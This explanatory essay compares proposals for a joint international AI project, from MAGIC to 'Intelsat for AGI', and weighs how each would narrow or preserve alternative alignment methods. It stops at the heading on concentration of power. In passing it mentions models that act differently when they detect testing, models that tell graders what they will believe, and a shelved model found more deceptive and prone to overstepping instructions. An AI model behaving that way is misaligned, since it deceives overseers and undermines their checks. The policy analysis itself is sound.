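# A single international AI project and the variety of alignment methods

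## What is a single international AI project, and what is an alignment bet?

A single international AI project is a proposed institution in which several governments would pool money, computer chips and researchers to build advanced AI together. People often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Much of its appeal is safety, because companies and countries that compete to build the most capable system have reason to hurry, and a shared project might let them slow down. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend, and different developers can try different methods. If one institution replaces those developers, the method it chooses may replace their separate attempts.

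### Frontier models and what they cost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in making one. In pretraining, developers feed billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound to a neural network, a very large web of adjustable connections. When the network makes a mistake, the training software changes the strengths of those connections (the "weights") so that the network does slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but no settled way of using it. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers may train it on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in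 which a score rewards some outputs and penalises others. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Neither stage involves writing out the rules by which the finished model acts.

The cost of computing power keeps the number of frontier developers small. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identified training as the part of development that needs the most computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the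 final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

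Followers can get by on much less. They can use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the stronger model must already exist. Distillation therefore adds followers but does not directly advance the frontier. If most computing goes to finding out what works, as in OpenAI's figures, then a team with an unproven safety method and no chips to test it on is probably not a serious competitor to a team that has chips.

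### Alignment, and betting on it

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Reliability is the hard part because training rewards outputs, and the same outputs can come from quite different tendencies inside the model. If graders reward a model for honest answers, a model that tends to tell the truth will score well, but so will one that tends to say whatever the graders will believe. The two give different answers only on questions the graders cannot check, which are the questions people would most want a very capable AI to answer.

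*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described building systems that act as intended in novel circumstances as a challenging problem that may grow harder. Neither looking inside a model nor testing it thoroughly before release can yet establish that it will do so. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in use. During 2025 it also became more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, and a model that can do this might behave well only in the test.

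How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think people could lose control of their future to systems far more intelligent than they are. They argue that a race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for alignment work and draws money and people away from it.

Developers have to choose alignment methods before anyone knows which will work. An alignment bet is a sustained investment in one approach, made under that uncertainty. One developer might write a statement of values and train its model to judge and correct its own answers against it. Another might concentrate on reading a model's internal activity, hoping to catch a dangerous plan before the model acts on it. A third might look for mathematical proofs that a system will stay within stated limits whatever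 input it receives. A fourth might hand much of the alignment research to AI systems, hoping they find methods that people would not find in time.

These methods are bets because a project commits staff, money and chips to them well before anyone can see how they perform on systems more capable than any that exist today. They also differ in what they need. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that research on models' inner workings may not require access to the newest models. Mathematical verification may suit collaboration between countries especially well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that every country gains if all adopt the same verification tools, and it names the UK's Safeguarded AI project among the efforts that could join forces.

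Methodological pluralism means that people who are free to disagree pursue several different approaches to the same problem at once. A single developer can layer several safeguards on one model so that each covers for the others' failures, which engineers call defence in depth. This is good practice, but it is not pluralism when one research director controls every safeguard. If the director decides that one layer is hopeless, work on it stops, and nobody else has the budget to show that the director was wrong.

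### Joint projects, exclusive and additional

A joint project is an AI development effort that the governments of several countries pay for and oversee. Many proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). There, AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

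What happens to developers outside a joint project matters most for the variety of alignment methods. An exclusive project is one whose members ban or stop frontier AI development outside it. An additional project works alongside existing developers.

Forethought's plan is exclusive because its members would agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project, though the project itself might hire several companies. The laboratory that Chatham House discusses would be additional to existing projects. It would concentrate on safety research, would probably not control the most capable models, and would depend on companies for access to them. Ho and colleagues doubted whether drawing safety researchers away from the leading developers would be worthwhile, and an additional project that hired enough of them could weaken the alignment bets it was supposed to supplement.

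A large international project could still have rivals. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observes that a "CERN for AGI" would leave competing companies in business and powerful countries with the same reasons to start their own projects. For the world to have only one developer, every capable country would have to bind itself to stop other projects, and he thinks it very questionable that the political will for this exists. A ban among only some countries is easier to imagine but would do less, since a coalition of democracies could close every rival project at home and still face one in China. Forethought accepts that its plan carries this risk.

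Three older institutions supply most of the names for these plans.

European governments founded CERN, a physics laboratory, in 1954 to share equipment too expensive for any one of them. It is governed by a council in which each member state has one vote. The CERN label suggests civilian science on shared machines and fits an additional project more naturally than an exclusive one.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Calling an AI project a "Manhattan Project" suggests haste and secrecy under a single government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a successful national AI project would probably absorb friendly developers and block adversaries.

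Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Members had votes in proportion to their use of the system. Calling an AI project an "Intelsat" suggests a commercial consortium in which governments invest for a return and private companies build the technology under contract.

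A plan's name is a poor guide to how it would affect other developers. Chatham House applies the CERN label to a safety laboratory, while Bostrom applies it to a project that would build AGI. Bostrom also notes that none of the three models would prevent rivals without further measures. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but the Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971, and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business.

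A Manhattan Project in the original sense would be a national project, not a joint one. Rendall and colleagues quote the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 asked the American government for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the wartime programme as the most closed form a national project can take, and argues instead for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The closest precedents for the exclusive project are the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority. Rendall and colleagues link them to current proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, and warn that these proposals face some of the same obstacles.

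### Methods, developers and power

The variety of alignment methods, the number of developers, and the distribution of power are different things that are easy to confuse. If nine governments own three AI developers in equal shares, and all three developers train their models on a written statement of values, then power is spread across nine governments and development across three developers, but there is only one alignment method.

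If the three companies merged, there would be one developer, but the nine governments would hold the same votes as before and the method would be the same. If the companies instead stayed separate and one switched to mathematical guarantees, the world would have two methods, with no change in the number of developers or in who owns them. If one government bought out the other eight, power would pass from nine owners to one, while the three companies kept using the same method.

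Real plans also vary the number of developers and the number of owners separately. In one version of his model, Bostrom imagines a single AGI company whose shares investors and governments all over the world could buy, so one developer would have very many owners. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes in a project that might employ several companies. Wide ownership therefore doesn't imply a variety of methods. The number of developers doesn't show how many alignment bets are being made either, because five companies might all rely on the same technique, and one institution could in principle pay for five different ones.

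Still, the number of developers affects the number of methods, because whoever controls a budget decides which methods it funds. When developers are independent, one can keep working on a method that another has rejected, without anybody's permission. After a merger, one management decides which methods get chips and staff.

The main benefit of an exclusive project comes from merging developers into one, which stops the race between them. Bostrom explains that a leading developer can pause to give its alignment team more time, but has less room to do so if others are close behind and would take the lead. Forethought therefore wants its project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, and holds that even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. But the merger also removes the independent developers where a rejected method could have survived, so it can leave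 the world with a single method of alignment.

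## What has been proposed, and how much would each plan consolidate?

How many alignment methods would survive a joint project depends on its terms, and the plans called "CERN for AI" or something similar have little in common. Useful points of comparison are whether members would ban frontier development elsewhere, how many frontier systems the project would build, who would choose the alignment method, and how many developers would remain. A plan can be strict on one point and loose on another.

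### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan, under which a single institution would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed its treaty would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. Cloud companies, which rent chips to almost every AI developer, would have to block larger runs, and member states would check on one another. Because better algorithms can get the same ability from less computing power, members would lower the limit over time. They would also keep AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

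Under the plan, only one frontier developer would remain, and MAGIC's founders would also settle much of how to approach alignment before the research began. Hausenloy and colleagues object that companies now train large networks that nobody understands and deal with safety afterwards. MAGIC would restrict that approach and look for new designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. Its researchers would first try to match existing models (GPT-4 was the yardstick in 2023) with systems they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

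That would be a bet on one approach to alignment, which the founders would make on everyone's behalf. A company that hoped to make large opaque networks safe, say by training them on a written statement of values, would have nowhere to continue that work. Yet Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. The rule about stopping makes the bet less reckless than it sounds, because if the proofs never come, the world misses out on more capable AI but doesn't get a dangerous system. A proof that looks right but covers the wrong thing would be worse. With only one developer in the world, no rival laboratory would have a reason to look for the mistake.

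The security rules would make dissent harder still. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, under secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects after they left. There are good reasons for these rules if a stolen model could do enormous harm. But a researcher whose idea was rejected could not take it elsewhere, and might never learn what colleagues in other compartments had already tried.

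Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research would probably go faster with a variety of approaches and research groups. They suggest a looser version of MAGIC, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but warn that this would weaken security and control somewhat. They leave open who would divide the computing power among the laboratories, and how independent the laboratories were in practice would depend on that.

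The MAGIC proposal sets aside political feasibility, though it describes one way the process could begin, with the United States and a few other countries adopting national moratoriums and then building a treaty on them. During that period there would be more than one frontier developer, unless no country outside the group had one.

### Brundage's gradual merger

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, published a more gradual plan in December 2024. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a civilian project that a few companies and countries would start and others would join. Participants would join in small, matching steps. One company might put in 1% of its computing power, a second would do the same, the first would go up to 3%, and so on, so that nobody had to take a large risk on the good faith of the others. Some promises could take effect only once enough participants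 had made them.

The work has four steps, and they affect the variety of alignment methods in quite different ways.

In the first step, members design secure chips and data centres. Companies might share a power supply and guards while each keeps its own chips, so each could continue with its own approach to alignment.

The second step is safety research. Companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and they would put a lot of computing power into AI systems that do safety research under human supervision. Outside scientists would get access to the most capable models to study their inner workings. Brundage points out that researchers currently do this sort of work either inside the companies or on open models that lag behind. Up to this point, his plan might well increase variety, because somebody with an unfashionable idea could test it on a system whose inner workings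 only a company's own staff can study today.

But members would also use the second step to agree on a single plan for what follows. The companies would work through the differences between their published safety policies and settle on one. Brundage expects some soft pressure to merge at this stage, since some designs and teams would stand up to the scrutiny better than others.

In the third step, members would select which of several competing systems or methods to scale up and deploy. They could not scale up everything, so they would pool their computing power, engineers and trade secrets and concentrate them on one system or a small number. Brundage also expects them to start moving computing power from automated safety research to making the chosen systems more capable. A method that was not selected would therefore lose computing power just when the strongest systems arrived and it would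 be most useful to know how it performed on them.

In the fourth step, members would distribute the results. People around the world might get remote access, smaller models or, in some cases, models they could download and run themselves. There would be many users and copies, but most of the advanced models would derive from the one or few systems that members had picked.

Brundage's plan has one advantage over MAGIC. Its members would choose a method after rival teams had spent some time examining one another's work, whereas MAGIC's founders would choose a broad method at the outset. The size of this advantage depends on whether evidence from the second step applies to the third, in which members would take AI well beyond human levels of intelligence. If a method can look good on weaker systems and then fail on stronger ones, a late choice is only a little better informed than an early one.

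Under Brundage's plan, governments and the public would comment on the rules for AI behaviour and on how much risk to accept. More important decisions would need wider consent, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. This would spread power but do little for the variety of methods. A citizens' panel can reasonably decide that a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is too high, but it is poorly placed to judge which of two training methods brings the chance below that level. The technical staff would probably make that decision, using the framework that members had agreed on in the second step.

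He also leaves open whether competing frontier projects would be illegal, which would depend on how far the collaboration had progressed. Early on, countries that had not joined could lawfully continue their own projects, and members would monitor them through surveillance and espionage. The plan would therefore begin by adding a project, which might or might not end up as the only one at the frontier. He doesn't want to replace private companies altogether, and the plan would not cover work well below the frontier.

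### Intelsat for AGI

The exclusive plan from Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", has the most detailed set of rules. He offers it tentatively and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but they are useful for showing who could overrule whom.

The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other governments and companies could buy shares, but only countries would have votes.

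The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training, and the remaining 23% would be offered for sale in stages. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what its alignment targets should be.

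Decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and everyone else together holds 48%, so nothing could pass over American objections. Whether the others could stop the United States is less clear. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the threshold. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought 22% of the project and their shares were left out of the count, the American 52% would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining shares, enough to meet the threshold alone. MacAskill may well intend the American share of the votes to stay at 52%, but he doesn't explain how it would. The requirement that six founders agree would be a second safeguard, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

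These rules cover alignment targets more than alignment methods. An alignment target is what developers want the AI to value or obey, which they usually set out in a constitution or model specification. An alignment method is how they get the AI to follow it. A board can vote that the AI must not be loyal to any one country, as MacAskill suggests it should, but engineers would still need a method for achieving that. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the governing board would by default have the final say on what the AGI is aligned to, even where the constitution is unclear. The argument assumes that alignment is achievable. It addresses who controls an AI that does as it is told and leaves aside whether any given method will produce one.

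The alignment method would come mainly from whoever builds the system. The project would contract development out to one or more companies (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and his draft treaty makes the choice of company another major decision. Governments would in effect choose an alignment method when they awarded the contract, though probably mostly for other reasons, such as price, speed and which company already had the best model. Members would also need a two-thirds vote to agree on a policy for scaling up safely.

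The number of contracts is one of the few things MacAskill leaves open. If only one company won a contract, the project would very likely adopt its approach, but with three winners it could keep three approaches, provided the companies' methods really differed.

The ban on outside training is also softer in the draft treaty than in his summary. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to do much AI research by itself. The project could change that threshold. An outside team could legally test a different alignment method without restriction below the threshold, but above it the team would need permission from the project, whose own method it would be competing with.

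Countries outside the project that gave up frontier training would get shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade with members. To stay decisively ahead, the project would also run training perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A country with enough chips of its own could still refuse the offer.

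MacAskill lists reduced innovation as a possible downside of centralising what private companies now do separately. He also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Governments could renegotiate the votes at that point, but reopening the choice of alignment method would be much harder because the project would already have used one to build AGI.

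### Projects that would add a developer

Other plans would leave existing developers alone. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants the European Union to build a public laboratory for trustworthy AI. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years, a single hub for researchers, and one to five separate computing centres. Like-minded countries outside the EU could take part, and private companies could build on the results. The laboratory would back several research approaches at once.

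CFG's three-year budget of €35 billion is large for public research but rather small for frontier development. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend roughly that much on computing and infrastructure in a year. CFG's laboratory might still contribute its own approach to alignment, particularly if its methods could be shown to work on smaller models. The budget may not be enough for a method that needs testing on the largest models.

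*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University's AI governance initiative, extends the idea beyond Europe. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers. The paper is addressed to "bridge powers", its term for countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the authors hope that a sufficiently inspiring project could bring many of them home.

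The main concern behind the partnership is dependence on foreign AI. A country that relies on it can have its access cut off, and has to live with values that somebody else built into the system. Alignment enters the argument indirectly. Because the partnership would have different goals from a company, it would make sense for it to try different alignment methods, and the proposal suggests work on trustworthiness and ethical behaviour. It recommends many small exploratory efforts and a few larger projects that train the biggest models and should differ from one another. Member states would oversee the partnership, while an appointed leadership would run it with considerable freedom.

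This plan is the most likely of these to add a complete alignment bet, with its own models and its own reasons for being different. But Abecassis and colleagues also promise members economic growth and stronger armed forces, and a government that mainly wanted those might prefer that the partnership copy the leading American company's approach. They also suggest pooling pretraining, so several of the large projects could start from the same base model and inherit the same flaws.

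Cost is another objection. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, but they cite other forecasts that are many times higher. They reply that DeepSeek and Mistral, a Chinese and a French company, came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. Most of the chips would still have to come from American companies, which would give the US government leverage over a project whose purpose is independence. If the partnership did reach the frontier, it would also add a competitor to the race that exclusive projects are supposed to end.

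In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a more modest safety project that would not build frontier models. It would have plenty of computing power and engineers, and it would study leading companies' models by agreement with them. Testing a model's behaviour is easy to arrange, because outsiders can use the same API as customers. Studying its inner workings requires the weights, and companies would be less nervous about sharing those of an older model. Ho and colleagues imagined the American and British governments leading the project with AI companies and civil society, but they did not think it had to be intergovernmental. It would be a joint project only if several governments funded and oversaw it.

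The number of frontier developers would stay the same, and each would still decide how to align its own models. The safety project could add to the variety of alignment methods by working for years on one that no company wanted to fund, but it could not make anyone use the result. A company in a hurry might ignore a method that was slower or more expensive than its own, however promising it looked, and nobody would learn how it worked on the most capable systems. Ho and colleagues suggested that company researchers could hold posts at both their company and the safety project. This was meant to keep safety expertise inside the companies, and it might also help new methods get adopted there.

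### Where matters stood in late 2026

The three plans that would consolidate frontier development all depend heavily on the United States. Brundage wants it involved early and ideally in the lead, MacAskill gives it most of the votes, and Hausenloy and colleagues picture it among the first countries to impose a moratorium. In the autumn of 2026, however, the US government was pursuing a different policy. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the message to the companies was to press ahead and police themselves. Earlier that month Trump had dismissed calls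 for tighter control of AI as a "sick conspiracy", a remark quoted by Steinbock (2026) in *Global AI Race and Existential Risks*, which argues for more international cooperation.

The accord leaves the six companies separate, and so does the best-known proposal to slow down from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

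In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes coordination between separate developers, without a joint project. He says that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he welcomes a new hotline through which the two governments can report AI incidents. Each company would keep its own alignment method, though common standards could make methods more alike if they specified which techniques to use. Standards that specified only which tests a model must pass would leave more room for different methods.

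Europe has gone furthest with the hardware. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and by November 2025 the EU had committed more than €20 billion to computing sites, according to Abecassis and colleagues. They list a German supercomputer, Jupiter, which was already running with 24,000 chips, and five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, due by 2027. Sites like these could support the kind of laboratory CFG wants, but they could equally well serve companies that train models with methods developed elsewhere, since the hardware does not determine the alignment method. Abecassis and colleagues were still urging governments to move from shared machines to a shared developer.

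In October 2026 CERN announced a partnership with Mistral to build a large AI model for physics. This is not a "CERN for AI", though headlines can give that impression. The partners have signed a statement of intent, and they want to train the model on billions of simulated proton collisions so that it can help reconstruct what happens in CERN's particle accelerator.

Discussion at the United Nations has been about rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* that Amodei, Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were due to brief the Security Council in September. In November, according to Al Jazeera, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework could one day include a ban on outside development, but Guterres asked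 for oversight of developers, which would not require them to merge.

None of these steps commits a government to an exclusive project. A group of countries could start one without the United States and ban frontier training at home, but about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power would be outside the project.

### The plans compared

If each plan worked as its authors hope, with every country they want on board, the results would be roughly as follows.

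| Plan | Is outside frontier development banned? | Frontier systems built by the project | Who chooses the alignment method? | Frontier developers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, worldwide above a computing limit | One programme, growing only as proofs of safety allow | The founders choose the broad approach and MAGIC's researchers fill it in | One, or a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories |
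| CERN for AI, from Brundage | Left open; perhaps at a late stage | One or a small number | Members, through a plan they agree on before scaling up | Several at first, then one leading project |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Yes for members, unless the project approves; other countries lose AI trade | Not fixed; depends on the contracts | Mostly the contractor; members choose the contractor and the alignment targets by a two-thirds vote | One project with one or more companies inside it |
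| European CERN for AI, from CFG | No | Not fixed | The laboratory's leadership, which would back several approaches | All existing ones, plus one |
| Bridge-power partnership, from Abecassis and colleagues | No | A few, meant to differ from one another | An appointed leadership that member states oversee | All existing ones, plus one |
| Safety project, from Ho and colleagues | No | None | The project for its own research; each company for its own models | All existing ones |

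## What would be gained, and could several developers gain it too?

The argument for putting frontier development into one project is mostly that it would allow more time for safety checks. A company that spends three extra months checking whether its model deceives people gives its rivals three months to overtake it. An exclusive project has no rivals among its members, so the same check would delay its work by three months without letting any of them overtake it.

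A single project might also have a bigger lead over everyone outside it. Five companies that each own a fifth of the chips are never far ahead of one another, but a project that owned all the chips could get far enough ahead of outsiders to stop for a while when a model started to behave oddly. The best time to stop would probably be when AI was about as capable as people, because researchers could then use it to study alignment and still have some chance of catching its mistakes.

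Safety researchers are scattered across companies that keep secrets from one another. A researcher at one company can't examine a rival's newest model, and may spend a year discovering that an idea fails when researchers at another company already know. A single project could give them all access to the same models and results. It would also have fewer sets of model weights to guard, and governments to help guard them. Security matters for the other gains too, since the project would lose its lead as soon as a competitor stole the model that produced it.

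Put this way, the case for a single project is strong. Having many alignment methods and no time to test any of them is not obviously better than having one method and two years to test it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about time into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

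Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

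The next step is to find an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

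The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while a small cut in safety still gives it the same advantage.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then get s − Δ instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by losing, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) can therefore set its safety no higher than 0.3 without giving the rival a reason to overtake. This formalizes the claim that a bigger lead gives a developer more time to be careful.

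There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two helps in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Reducing enmity also helps. When no team knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. This matters for plans to keep several developers and make them less hostile.

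Lower enmity and a larger μ each reduce the risk in all three cases, but the effect of adding teams varies. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model also assumes that there is no regulator, that precautions always slow a team down, and that only the first AI matters. If several developers each deployed a dangerous system, the world would face several chances of disaster. The most worrying assumption for the choice of alignment method is that any team can reach complete safety (s = 1) if it is willing to slow down enough. In the model, a team with no competitors does this and the risk falls to zero, but a real project with no competitors could spend as long as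 it liked on a method that doesn't work. The model also ignores the losers' safety, so it can show the benefits of a merger but not the harm that might come from losing another team's better method.

### Would one project slow down?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson assessed most of these gains in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They considered a merger of western developers into one project close to the American government. That isn't quite a joint project, but much of their analysis applies to one.

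They expect a merger to reduce racing among western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another. Without a merger, governments could regulate the companies so that they have less to gain from rushing. Competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. Companies have a reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

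A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 gives this some support. The company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which had been planned for October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to complete a task.

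So a company can hold a model back while competing closely with others, without a merger, but this is one decision by one company. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, which suggests that customers may punish a delay more readily than they reward the caution behind it. He also thinks that companies further behind have huge incentives to release their own models anyway. OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision set OpenAI back by weeks, but solving a hard alignment problem might take years.

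The effect on the West's lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling western chips should lengthen the lead, which would allow more time for a pause. Hadshar and Davidson list several ways this could go wrong. China might centralise too, and might do it more efficiently. It might try to slow the western project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the project, or it could run short of new ideas because fewer groups were looking for them. And if governments had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial time might be politically harder, however large the lead.

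A joint project would face that last problem just as a national one would. The larger training runs in MacAskill's plan would speed AI up. He says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over when to stop, but the exchange is worthwhile only if the members do stop.

Recent evidence makes the shortage of time look worse than it did in 2024. The best measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier AI, spent 11 weeks going through internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from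 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

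If other developers have sped up as much, a follower can close a given gap in ability in half the time, and the leader can pause for only half as long. That is as good a reason to want a rule that slows everybody down as it is to want a bigger lead. The assessment also illustrates a drawback of rivalry that the race model leaves out. Competing companies have a sound commercial reason to hide the facts that outsiders need to judge the danger. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

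### Theft

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but they distinguish weak points that increase with the number of projects from those that increase with a project's size. One enormous project could have more employees and buildings than several smaller ones combined. It would also be a more tempting target for spies, who might start earlier, before its defences were ready.

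They think a merger would protect models better from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and would have more reason to try. Governments could also protect several companies, or make strong security a condition of doing business. MacAskill notes that involving more countries could make security harder than in a purely American project, since more people would have access and there would be more governments for spies to target.

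### Concentration of power

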